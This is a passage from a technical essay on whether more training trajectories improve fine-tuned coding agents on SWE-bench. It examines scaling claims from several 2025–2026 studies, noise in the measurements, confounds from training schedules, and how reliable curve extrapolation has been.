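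Their own result with the full set of 5,016 trajectories was 40.2%. The gain from 500 to 5,016 trajectories is 12 points, or 3.6 per doubling, but the two models differ in more than the amount of data. The 500 trajectories came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the 5,016 came from the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yang and colleagues had also found by then which kinds of planted bug produced the most useful trajectories, and they collected more of those. Some of the 12 points come from these changes. They state the strong conclusion as motivation at the start of the paper, before showing any curve, when they describe open coding models as "bottlenecked by the lack of large-scale, high-quality training data".

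The curve in *SWE-Dev* is longer but uses less strictly filtered data. Its trajectories came from the open model DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers removed only those that had run out of turns, without checking the rest against tests. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about two points per doubling of the training data, and the 32-billion-parameter model improved more sharply, to 34.0%. Allowing the larger model up to 75 rounds instead of 30 during evaluation raised its score to 36.6% with no further training data.

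They also used a language model to compare each trajectory's final code change with the reference solution, kept the closest 65%, and got nearly the same scores. If scores rise two points with each doubling of the data, losing 35% of it should lower them by only about 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500. The experiment was too small to show whether the discarded trajectories were useless or as useful as the rest.

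### Skywork-SWE and the strong conclusion

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) draw the strong conclusion most plainly, in *Skywork-SWE*. They built 10,169 tasks from 2,531 repositories with an automated pipeline and collected training data by having a range of models attempt them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 20% of the tasks it tried, and most of the others solved fewer than 18%. After filtering, 8,209 successful trajectories remained. The model trained on them solved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and its score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of trajectories, with "no signs of saturation". They concluded that high-quality data tested by running the code "remain the primary bottleneck for SWE code agents".

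The curve supports the weak conclusion well, because it rises over a wide range and every training trajectory had passed the tests. The strong conclusion needs evidence about alternatives, and the same paper reports large gains from them. When the trained agent made eight attempts at each task and a separate critic model picked one, the score rose from 38.0% to 47.0%. At 4.3 points per doubling, the rate calculated below from SWE-Gym and Skywork-SWE, a team would need about 27,000 more trajectories to gain those nine points through data. The comparison is not quite fair, because eight attempts cost eight times as much on every task, while trajectories are paid for once. Which is cheaper depends on how much the team will use the agent, and a learning curve doesn't show that.

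Zeng, Li and colleagues also found that the software around the model mattered more than the model's size, and they say that training data and well-designed software together drive performance. This is more cautious than their conclusion.

The argument seems to use "bottleneck" to mean both something that is hard to get and something that is the best use of a budget. Yang and colleagues, as well as Zeng, Li and colleagues, describe at length how scarce trajectories for coding agents were in 2025 and how slow they were to make. But this scarcity does not show that getting more trajectories is the best use of a budget. It counts slightly against that idea, because a high price per trajectory means fewer points per dollar, and the strong conclusion is about gains for the same cost.

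### Checking the forecasts against SWE-Master

These papers predicted a direction, and later work can check the numbers their scores imply. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) reports that the same base model's score rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as its fine-tuning set grew from 0 to 60,000 samples. The paper describes the growth as logarithmic, with the benefit of more data beginning to plateau beyond 48,000 samples.

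The earlier studies give a simple forecast to compare with this result. From SWE-Gym to Skywork-SWE, the number of trajectories grew from 491 to 8,209, or log₂(8,209/491) = 4.06 doublings, and the score rose by 17.4 points, or 4.3 points per doubling. Going from 8,209 to 60,000 trajectories adds another 2.87 doublings, so a straight line would have predicted 38.0 + 2.87 × 4.3 = 50.3%. The actual score was 7.5 points higher, and the slope over this stretch was 19.8/2.87 = 6.9 points per doubling.

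The slope within R2E-Gym, 2.5 points per doubling, would have given an even lower forecast of about 45%. So the groups that reported "no signs of saturation" were right that much higher scores were possible with the same base model, but extending their lines would have produced forecasts that were too low.

The joined line also suggests that the gain per doubling was growing, from 4.3 points to 6.9, as in the lower half of an S-shaped curve. But the curve within SWE-Master was flattening, so the two trends cannot both describe the effect of data alone.

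The 60,000 samples may count each trajectory once per training pass. Song and colleagues list 12,567 trajectories left for fine-tuning after all their filters, and they trained for five passes, which makes 62,835 samples. That is close to 60,000 but does not prove that the samples were counted this way. If they were, the model learned from only about one and a half times as many distinct trajectories as Skywork-SWE. The graph would then be a training curve whose plateau begins during the fourth pass, and it would give no evidence about the effect of adding new trajectories.

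The line from SWE-Gym through Skywork-SWE forecasts 40.6% at 12,567 trajectories, 17 points below the actual score. If the extra trajectories, 0.61 of a doubling, explained the whole 19.8-point lead over Skywork-SWE, the gain would be 32 points per doubling. No learning curve in these studies is nearly that steep, so most of the lead would have to come from something other than the number of trajectories.

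Even if all 60,000 samples are distinct, the plateau is weak evidence. The step from 48,000 to 60,000 is only about a third of a doubling. At 6.9 points per doubling, it should add 2.2 points, or 11 tasks out of 500. A gain of that size could easily go undetected in a single evaluation.

### Why the studies do not form one learning curve

Between these studies nearly everything changed besides the amount of training data.

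| Work | Training trajectories | Teachers | Agent software in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 491 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| Jain and colleagues | 3,321 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Own scaffold, built on OpenHands | 34.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
| Zeng, Li and colleagues | 8,209 | Mixture, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 | OpenHands | 38.0% |
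| Song and colleagues | 60,000 samples | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | R2E-Gym's scaffold | 57.8% |

The effect of these changes is easiest to see when the amount of data is held fixed. With about 500 trajectories, SWE-Gym reached 20.6%, R2E-Gym about 27.5% and SWE-smith 28.2%. At 4.3 points per doubling, the 7.6-point gap between the lowest and the highest equals the gain from 1.8 doublings. Choosing the better recipe for 500 trajectories therefore helped about as much as having more than three times as many trajectories of the worse kind.

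The same thing explains how 5,016 trajectories could beat 8,209. Yang and colleagues used one strong teacher, while Zeng, Li and colleagues pooled successful trajectories from many models, some of which solved fewer than one task in ten. The agent software also differed. Zeng, Li and colleagues ran the SWE-smith model in OpenHands, the open-source scaffold they used for all their own tests, and report that their model beat it by 6.8 points. The SWE-smith model must therefore have scored about 31.2% there, compared with 40.2% in SWE-agent, the scaffold in which its training trajectories were recorded. Changing the scaffold thus lowered the same model's score by nine points and reversed the order of the two models.

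Neither ranking is the correct one. A model trained only on trajectories from one scaffold is at a disadvantage in another, so the OpenHands test favoured the Skywork-SWE model. But someone who connected the published scores with a line would have attributed a 2.2-point fall to adding 3,193 trajectories. Zeng, Li and colleagues warn that scores can differ substantially even between versions of OpenHands.

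Limits on the length of an attempt also affected the scores. The Skywork-SWE model solved 28.2% of the tasks when allowed 10 turns and 38.0% when allowed 100. Song and colleagues allowed 150 turns and trained on trajectories of up to 80,000 tokens, while Zeng, Li and colleagues had a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Trajectories of more than 50 rounds often exceeded that smaller limit, so the Skywork-SWE model may have had few long attempts to learn from.

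Song and colleagues also had the teachers attempt every task between 3 and 12 times, and dropped the tasks that always succeeded or always failed as trivial or hopeless. Training on a random sample of all successful trajectories gave 54.2%, and training on trajectories selected this way gave 57.8%. The 3.6-point gain is nearly what doubling the data would add at the slope between SWE-Gym and Skywork-SWE. The selection needs several attempts per task, but a team that samples repeatedly to collect trajectories already has those attempts.

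The history from SWE-Gym to SWE-Master gives some support to a broad version of the strong conclusion. The base model stayed the same, its score under supervised fine-tuning almost tripled, and much of what changed was the data: where the trajectories came from, how long they were and which ones the developers kept. A developer in 2025 who said that open coding agents lacked good data was probably right. The learning curves were evidence for the narrower claim that more trajectories of the kind already collected would help, and the gains from adding those were smaller.

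Other work from 2026 suggests the same. In *SWE-Next* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than SWE-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model had. The smaller model was trained on trajectories from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which are much stronger teachers than those of 2024. The researchers concluded that the quality of trajectories matters at least as much as their number. To separate the two effects, a study has to vary the selection while holding the number fixed. *SWE-Prime* (2026) does this by comparing a selected set of trajectories with all 32,161 successful ones and with a random 10% of them, under the same training settings. Without the random 10%, a good result from the selected set could mean either that selection helped or that the extra trajectories were unnecessary.

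### Later curves and where coding agents stand now

Researchers continued to draw such curves through 2026, with much larger datasets. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes agents that learn from trajectories in which the teacher never ran any code, so the data is easy to produce in bulk. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% with 4,000 training samples and 49.1% with 150,000. That is an average gain of 1.3 points per doubling over 5.2 doublings, and the researchers note that returns diminished as the dataset grew.

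Here the weak conclusion holds over the whole range, since the score was still rising at 150,000 samples. But at the average slope, the next percentage point would take about 100,000 more samples, and even more if the curve keeps flattening. The researchers call the scaling of such trajectories "a primary driver of model performance", although the model had reached 42.1% with less than 3% of the data. That is already higher than the 38.0% scored by Skywork-SWE, a model more than twice the size trained on about twice as many examples.

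*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that the success rates of four combinations of model and scaffold rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that none showed saturation. The paper infers that a larger training set would bring further gains. If some of the later steps repeat earlier examples, the graph is a training curve, and the inference needs an experiment that varies only the amount of data.

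The scores of 2024 and 2025 are now out of date. Song and colleagues list three open models, MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, that had reached 73% to 74% on SWE-bench Verified by February 2026. Their own agent reached 61.4% after reinforcement learning. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), and developers have moved to harder tests. One is FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026. It grades an agent's change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

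For a team deciding what to buy, the most useful entry in Song and colleagues' list may be one of the smaller models, Qwen3-Coder-30B. This successor to the model that all these groups fine-tuned scored 51.6% in OpenHands as released. A team that switched to it would have beaten every result in the 2025 studies above without collecting any trajectories, although its makers presumably used plenty of training data.

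## Noise, few points and unequal training runs

People who take a rising learning curve as evidence that more data will help assume that the difference in data caused the gap between two points. Chance can also produce a gap, because a success rate measured on a few hundred tasks is only an estimate. Unequal training can too, because a model given more examples usually also gets more training steps.

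### The error of a single success rate

Suppose an agent solves each of *N* test tasks with probability *p*. Each task contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *N* independent results divides the variance by *N*. The standard error of the success rate is therefore

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a success rate of 20% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.16/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A measured 20% is therefore compatible with a true rate between about 16.5% and 23.5%. The standard error is largest at 50% success, at 2.2 points. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take 2,000 tasks.

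Pan and colleagues report an error bar of ±2.1 points for their score of 20.6%, where the formula gives ±1.8, and ±1.3 for the base model's 7.0%, where it gives ±1.1. All twelve error bars in their main results are wider than the formula's values. The reason is unclear, because they explain how they calculated variance only for a separate experiment with repeated attempts. Still, the formula gives roughly the right size.

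The formula describes how much the score would vary across different sets of 500 tasks of the same kind. Every point on a learning curve uses the same tasks, and a task that is too hard for one model is usually too hard for the next, so part of the error cancels when points are compared. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 coding tasks with five runs per task, therefore reports one interval for the choice of tasks and another for the variation between runs on fixed tasks. It compares two agents using the difference in their scores on each task.

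Comparing models on a learning curve task by task requires no extra evaluation runs. Suppose one model solves 75 of 500 tasks, a model trained on more data solves 100, and both solve 60 of the same tasks. Treating the two scores as independent gives the five-point gap a standard error of 2.4 points. Counting only the tasks on which the models disagree, 40 solved only by the model with more data and 15 only by the other, reduces the standard error to 1.5 points.

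### Other sources of chance

The same agent can score differently each time it runs a benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. It ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 trajectories in total. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

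Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, although it should make a model deterministic. For one model, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Small numerical differences change a token, typically within the first 1% of the trajectory, and the agent then runs a different command and sees a different result. Pan and colleagues tested their agents at temperature zero, so their learning curve also contains this noise.

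Training adds its own variation, through the random seed and the choice of subset. Shen and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.9 points over three seeds for their two 32-billion-parameter agents. Much of this may come from the test runs, since two models that they only tested each varied by 1.3 points. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance between trained image classifiers as

$$\sigma^2(n) = \sigma_0^2 + \hat{\sigma}^2/n$$

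The first term covers initialisation and optimisation. The second covers which *n* examples happened to be in the subset, so small subsets are noisier than large ones. Nested subsets can hide this second source of variation. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) takes eleven nested subsets, from 128 to 131,072 text sequences, from a single random ordering, so it has to check separately whether other random subsets give similar results.

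A developer can also add error by testing several saved checkpoints of each model and reporting the best score. If all the checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of two scores will on average be 0.8 points too high, and the best of sixteen 2.6 points too high. A team that saves a checkpoint every hundred steps will have eight times as many checkpoints to choose from when the dataset is eight times as large. Going from two checkpoints to sixteen over three doublings of the data would add about 0.6 points per doubling to the slope, even if the agent did not improve. Hoiem and colleagues recommend drawing learning curves on a validation set and evaluating the final model once on the test set.

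### How the error grows in a forecast

In the constructed example, an agent scored 10%, 15% and 20% after training on 125, 250 and 500 trajectories. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. This is roughly the combined effect of 1.5 points of variation from the test runs and 1.0 point from training, since √(1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.8.

With three evenly spaced points, the slope of the least-squares line is half the difference between the last score and the first. Its standard error is

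$$\frac{\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2}}{2} = 1.3 \text{ points per doubling}$$

The line passes through the average score, 15%, at 250 trajectories. That average has an error of 1.8/√3 = 1.0. The forecast for 64,000 trajectories lies eight doublings from there, so it multiplies the error of the slope by eight:

$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + (8 \times 1.27)^2} = 10.2 \text{ points}$$

The log-linear forecast is therefore 55% with a standard error of about 10 points, and two standard errors either way give a range of 35% to 75%. This range assumes that the straight line is correct, so it doesn't include the additional uncertainty from the disagreement between formulas.

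The estimate of how much data to buy is even less certain. For a target of 40%, moving the slope by one standard error either way changes the estimate from 8,000 trajectories to about 3,900 or 27,000.

Three points also give very little evidence of whether a curve is flattening. A developer can check by comparing the second gain with the first, but the difference between them has a standard error of 1.8 × √6 = 4.4 points. In the constructed example, both gains are five points. If the agent had instead stopped improving at 250 trajectories, the second gain would be zero and the difference would be five points, barely more than one standard error. Pan and colleagues saw no saturation, but they had only three sizes and scores about this noisy, so their curve could not have ruled it out.

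More measurements help, but how much depends on where they are added. The table shows the error of the slope and of the forecast at 64,000 trajectories for several designs, assuming 1.8 points of error per run.

| Design | Error of the slope | Error of the forecast | Trajectories processed per pass | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sizes, 125 to 500, one run each | 1.3 | 10.2 | 875 | 1,500 |
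| 5 sizes, 125 to 500, one run each | 1.1 | 9.1 | 1,406 | 2,500 |
| 3 sizes, 125 to 500, four runs each | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| 5 sizes, 125 to 2,000, one run each | 0.6 | 4.1 | 3,875 | 2,500 |
| 5 sizes, 125 to 2,000, four runs each | 0.3 | 2.0 | 15,500 | 10,000 |

Adding training-set sizes within the same range barely reduces the error. Extending the range upwards by two doublings reduces it more than running everything four times, and takes less than half as many test attempts. However, it requires 1,500 new trajectories, which would cost about $780 at the SWE-smith price of $0.52 each. Extending the range downwards is cheaper but less useful, because the straight line already reaches 0% at about 31 trajectories.

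Repeated runs reduce random error only from the steps they repeat. Testing one trained model four times averages out variation in the agent's behaviour between tests, but not variation between training runs.

### Unequal amounts of training

A training step updates the model once, using one batch of examples. If a developer makes *E* passes (epochs) over *n* examples in batches of *B*, the run takes *E* × *n*/*B* steps. Pan and colleagues made up to five passes in batches of eight, so training took up to about 307 steps on their full set of 491 trajectories and up to about 77 on a quarter of it. The model trained on a quarter of the data also had a quarter of the updates, so the curve shows the combined effect of more data and more updates.

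An experiment on reasoning models shows how much updates can affect results. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, with one update per example. They separately varied the number of distinct examples and the number of passes over them, then tested the model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

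| Distinct examples | Passes | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 6,400 | 26.1% |
| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 10.6% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 25,600 | 35.5% |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1% |
| 25,600 | 1 | 25,600 | 13.3% |

Compared with one pass over 6,400 examples, four passes over the same examples raised accuracy by 13.5 points, while one pass over 25,600 examples, which takes the same number of updates as the four passes, raised it by 2.7. The slope of a learning curve from this experiment depends on the training schedule. With one pass at every size, accuracy rises by 1.4 points per doubling of the data between 6,400 and 25,600 examples. With sixteen passes, it rises by 4.7 points per doubling between 400 and 1,600.

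Kopiczko and colleagues started from models with no instruction tuning, and part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. In a companion experiment on broader data, models completed only 24% of their answers after one training pass, compared with about 89% after 32. The effect is probably smaller for coding agents, which usually start from models that already follow instructions. But coding agents also have to learn basic habits such as submitting an edit, and learning these may depend more on the number of updates than on the variety of examples.

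Developers often choose the learning rate and number of passes on the full dataset, then reuse them for the subsets. If the small subsets needed more passes, their scores will be too low, making the curve too steep and the forecast too high. With the number of passes fixed, larger subsets get more training steps, so part of the measured gain comes from the extra steps. That gain stops once the model has trained long enough, but the extrapolated curve still includes it.

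The bias can also make extra data look harmful. *C-VARC* (2025), on teaching Chinese social values to language models, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two passes on 5,000 and on 10,000 examples. Its score on a test of moral judgement was 84.9 with the smaller set and 82.0 with the larger. A single pass over the 10,000 examples, which took 625 steps against 626 for the smaller set, scored 85.2. This suggests that the extra steps caused the fall, though the comparison used only one seed.

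An obvious remedy is to give every model the same number of training steps. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) does this for six nested training sets, so a larger set adds distinct data without extra optimisation. However, the smaller sets then get more passes, which can favour them. In the reasoning experiment, the score with equal updates fell from 26.1% after sixteen passes over 400 examples to 10.6% after one pass over 6,400. A learning curve with equal steps would therefore have sloped downwards by almost four points per doubling of the data.

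Both rules bias the curve, so a fair curve needs a training schedule suited to each size. Hoiem and colleagues select the initial learning rate once, on one subset, but set the schedule separately for each training set. They train on two thirds of the set, lower the learning rate when the error on the remaining third stops falling, and then repeat that schedule on the whole set.

### The OpenSWE scaling curves

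*daVinci-Env*, published in March 2026, makes an ambitious scaling claim for coding agents. Its dataset, OpenSWE, has 45,320 coding environments built from real changes to software repositories. The researchers sampled attempts from a teacher model, GLM-4.7, and kept about 13,000 successful trajectories from tasks it solved in one or two of four attempts. They fine-tuned models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters and tested both in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

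| Model | Scaffold | Success rate at the last point | Correlation with the logarithm of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | SWE-Agent | 62.4% | 0.893 |
| 32 billion | OpenHands | 59.8% | 0.882 |
| 72 billion | SWE-Agent | 66.0% | 0.911 |
| 72 billion | OpenHands | 65.0% | 0.972 |

The horizontal axis shows training steps, not trajectories. All models train for five passes in batches of 128, so a run on *n* trajectories takes 5*n*/128 steps. The last points, at about 484 steps for SWE-Agent and 544 for OpenHands, correspond to roughly 12,400 and 13,900 trajectories, so they are the runs on the full data.

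The earlier points are harder to interpret because the paper is unclear about how they were produced. It describes building subsets of varying sizes, which suggests a separately trained model for each point. But it also refers to early and final checkpoints and to gaps that widen as training progresses, which suggests the points are checkpoints from a single run. If the models were trained separately, the OpenHands point at step 199 is a model trained for five passes on about 5,100 trajectories. If there was a single run, it is a model that had made fewer than two passes over all 13,900.

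If each point is a separate model, the number of training steps grows in exact proportion to the amount of data. A larger dataset with the same five passes would then probably bring further gains, at least for a while, but more passes over the existing data might bring some of those gains for much less money. If the points are checkpoints, the first pass ends at about step 109 and all later steps repeat old trajectories, so the graph would be a training curve.

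The paper bases its forecast of further gains on the straight-line fits and on the upward trend at the last points. The correlations are weak evidence for a straight line. An agent that scored 40, 48, 52, 54 and 55 at five successive doublings of the data would be levelling off, with each gain half the one before, yet its scores would still have a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the data. Three of the four OpenSWE curves have a lower correlation than that.

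The paper also concludes that the larger model gains more from scaling. With SWE-Agent, the larger model's lead grew from 3.1 points to 3.6. Each score is an average of two test runs, so a change in the lead has a standard error of about two points at the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. With OpenHands, the lead was 5.2 points at both step 199 and step 544.

Building the environments and trajectories cost about $1.47 million, so a few more training runs to find out what produced the gains would be worthwhile. Ten passes over half the trajectories take as many steps as five passes over all of them. If the two runs scored about the same, the number of steps would explain most of the rise, whereas a clearly better score with all the trajectories would mean the extra data had helped. This test would take one additional full-length run per model, or several to average out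 the noise.

### What fair runs cost

Running three seeds at each of the four sizes on the SWE-smith trajectories' learning curve takes as much training as about 5.6 full runs, plus 6,000 test attempts. Trying two, five and ten passes at every size, instead of only five, more than triples the training.

A design that takes less compute repeats training mostly on the small subsets. Hoiem and colleagues split the training data into non-overlapping parts and trained 16 models on the smallest size, then 8, 4, 2 and 1 as the size doubled, so the models at each size together used the whole dataset once. With four sizes, this design trains 15 models with the compute of four full runs. If each run has an error of 1.8 points, the error of the slope falls from 0.8 points per doubling with one run per size to 0.5. The spread among the small models also shows how much the choice of subset matters.

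They also suggest that four models, one for each size, may be enough for a standard evaluation. That advice is based on image classifiers, for which they set the standard deviation from initialisation and optimisation at 0.14 points, about a tenth of the typical variation between runs of a coding agent. For agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. If a curve rises by two points per doubling, comparing two neighbouring sizes would take 18 runs, or 9,000 test attempts.

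Kopiczko and colleagues found that test accuracy kept improving while the error on held-out training data, which developers often use to decide when to stop, was rising. To choose the number of passes through the training data, they suggest tracking how often the model correctly predicts the next token of its own training examples, because the gains levelled off once it had nearly memorised them. This check takes almost no extra computation, but the evidence for it comes from reasoning models. For agents, it is safer to set aside some tasks that are in neither the training data nor the final test, and to use them to pick both the number of passes and the checkpoint. These tasks add more test runs, and results on a small set of them are noisy. On the 44 test tasks from a single repository, the score of one of Shen and colleagues' agents varied by seven points between seeds.

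## Whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range

Even if every point on a learning curve is accurate, a forecast requires the curve to keep following the same formula after the last point. The log-linear fit, the power law with a floor and the log-sigmoid differ in how fast the gains shrink, but all three always rise smoothly. Real learning curves sometimes level off early, jump, bend sharply or turn downwards.

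### Shapes that break a forecast

Most curves eventually approach a ceiling because more data of the same kind cannot remove the remaining errors. A line through the earlier, steeper points then runs too high. An apparent ceiling may be false, though, because gains that are each too small to notice can still add up. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (Chang, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) looked for the point where a text classifier's gains from further data fell below a small threshold. For IMDB film reviews, it placed that point at 36% of the training set. The estimated accuracy there differed from the accuracy with the full set by 2.4 points, and on another set of reviews the difference was 5.6 points.

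Some curves stay flat at first and then rise. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of arithmetic, where performance improves late and sharply. A likely cause is that the task depends on a skill the model acquires only after enough examples. Counting only complete successes can also produce this shape. A team that measured only the flat part would wrongly conclude that more data does not help.

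A kink is a lasting change of slope, which can occur when one source of improvement runs out and a slower one remains. Coding agents' learning curves probably have a kink near the start, once the agents have learned to operate the scaffold. A slope fitted to data that includes that first jump would be too steep for the rest of the curve.

Performance can also get worse for a while as training data is added and then recover, which researchers call peaking, or double descent in deep neural networks. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) traces the first observation to 1989, in a simple linear classifier. The classifier's error often peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of measurements per example. The model is least stable at that point because its calculation divides by small quantities estimated from the data, which turns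 small errors in the estimates into large errors in the result. With more examples, the estimates become more stable and the error falls again. A forecast from points just before the peak is too pessimistic, and one from the steep recovery just after it is too optimistic.

In some models, test error peaks when the number of training examples matches the number of parameters. By that rule, an agent with billions of parameters trained on a few thousand trajectories would be far from its peak, but the rule comes from much simpler models.

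Dipping is a decline in performance that more data never reverses, so the best model is one trained on a limited amount of data. Loog and Viering name two conditions for it: no model of the chosen type can represent the task perfectly, and training minimises something other than the test score. Fine-tuned agents clearly meet the second condition, because training reduces the error in predicting the teacher's next token, while the test counts completed tasks. This does not make a decline likely, but it means theory does not rule one out.

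Dipping is a fall in performance as more data from the same source is added. When Pan and colleagues added trajectories from their own weaker model, the score fell, but this was not dipping because the source of the data had also changed.

### How common irregular curves are

The largest collection of learning curves is the Learning Curve Database, LCDB. When its makers published the first version in 2022, they concluded that the large majority of curves were well-behaved, meaning that performance always improves with more data and the gains keep shrinking. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested that conclusion on a new version with 28 learning algorithms, 265 datasets and four times as many training-set sizes. They estimated each curve from 25 repetitions and counted a violation of either property only if it was statistically significant.

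On 72 carefully chosen datasets, 14.3% of the curves were ill-behaved. At some point, performance got worse on 11.1% of all curves and the gains grew instead of shrinking on 10.3%, with some curves doing both. Dipping occurred in 7.1% and peaking in 4.4%. The test can produce up to 5% false positives, so the peaking rate is not clearly above chance. The same test found a lower rate of ill-behaved curves, 8.1%, in the first version of the database, partly because its widely spaced training-set sizes hide short irregularities.

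The share of irregular learning curves was 1.5% for decision trees, 27.9% for small neural networks and 58.1% for one kind of support vector machine. Some neural networks improved suddenly at a certain training-set size, a pattern that Yan and colleagues had not previously seen documented on real data. Some peaks came from an interaction between batch size and training-set size, so the training schedule caused them rather than the data. Standardising the input data removed most of the irregularities in the neural networks' curves.

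These results are only a rough guide to agents, because the datasets are tabular and mostly small, and Yan and colleagues did not tune the algorithms for each training-set size. But with 25 repetitions per point, they would detect dips that an agent developer with one run per size would miss or dismiss as noise.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined language model results on 46 tasks from an earlier study, plotting task scores against the model's pretraining error instead of the amount of data. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. The experimental setup also mattered. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, even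 though both groups trained on some of the same text. On a different test, one group's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of pretraining error.

### Formulas that allow for breaks

None of the usual formulas can describe a curve that falls and then recovers. Caballero and colleagues proposed one that can. With a single break, it is

$$E(n) = \alpha + \eta\, n^{-\gamma}\,\bigl[\,1 + (n/n_{\text{break}})^{1/s}\,\bigr]^{-s\Delta}$$

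Without the square brackets, this is the power law with a floor. The factor in brackets adds a break between two stretches that are nearly straight on log-log axes. The break occurs around *n*break, Δ is how much the slope changes there, and a smaller *s* makes the change sharper. If the slope changes sign, the curve switches between rising and falling. Each further break adds another such factor, so a curve that worsens for a while and then recovers needs two factors.

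Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula, usually with one break, to the smaller sizes on each curve and tested it on the larger ones. Of the five formulas they compared, it forecast the larger sizes most accurately on 69% of the image classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The next best formula was the most accurate on 14% and 10%, respectively.

A more recent test found no such advantage. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used both the broken law and a plain power law to forecast the accuracy of language models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models used in the fit. Both were off by less than three points on average, and the power law did slightly better. The test excluded runs that scored less than five points above random guessing because those scores were too erratic. This removed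 most of any early flat stretch, where the broken law should have the greatest advantage.

A formula with one break has six constants, too many to fit reliably to the three to five points on a typical agent's curve. Fitting it also can't locate a break beyond the data, because a curve that has not begun to bend is consistent with a break at the next dataset size, a break at a much larger one, or no break at all.

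### How accurate forecasts have been

The clearest evidence of how forecast errors grow with distance beyond the measured range comes from a 2022 image recognition study by Lucas and colleagues. They fitted formulas to results from subsets of an initial dataset, then compared the forecasts with the scores of models trained on more data. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on ImageNet, in percentage points.

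| Images used for the fit | Largest forecast | Power law with a floor | Logarithm | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times the data | 23.9 | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 5 times the data | 10.1 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2 times the data | 5.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

The errors for the power law and the logarithm are more than four times as large for a tenfold extrapolation as for a twofold one. Even over a single doubling, they are about as large as the gain an agent usually gets from doubling its data. When fitted to half the data, at least one formula was within a point of the true value on each of the seven tasks, but the best formula differed between tasks, so a team with one new task cannot know in advance which to trust.

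The arctangent had the smallest errors on ImageNet but overestimated how much data was needed. Because it flattens early, it implied that reaching 67% accuracy would take about 4.5 million images, when 900,000 were enough. The power law and the logarithm forecast scores that were too high, so they underestimated the data needed. A team that relied on the power law and could collect data only once might gather as little as 43% of the images it needed for some ImageNet targets.

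Because the power law can underestimate how much data is needed, Lucas and colleagues raised the performance target by a fixed margin, which they set using an earlier image dataset. With this correction, the estimates for ImageNet were high enough at every target. On a self-driving car task with only one round of data collection, the correction raised the estimate from 58% of the required data to about 25 times the required amount. With five rounds, the excess was only 7%.

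Chang and colleagues report much better results for text. They trained small language models from scratch on four classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. They used 1% to 10% of the data in steps of one percentage point and fitted a combination of three formulas to the results. Its forecasts for 55% to 100% of the data were off by about 0.9 points on average. They doubt whether this accuracy would carry over to harder tasks such as question answering. If the curves for these simpler tasks were already flattening in the measured range, even a simple forecast could have been close.

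A fitted formula should be compared with the simplest forecast, that the score will not change. *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) makes this comparison using the first version of LCDB. In predicting the exact score at 4,096 examples, an S-shaped formula was more accurate on average than carrying forward the last measured score, by up to about four points when the measured part of the curve was short. The formula did worse on curves that fell before they rose, because it extended the fall.

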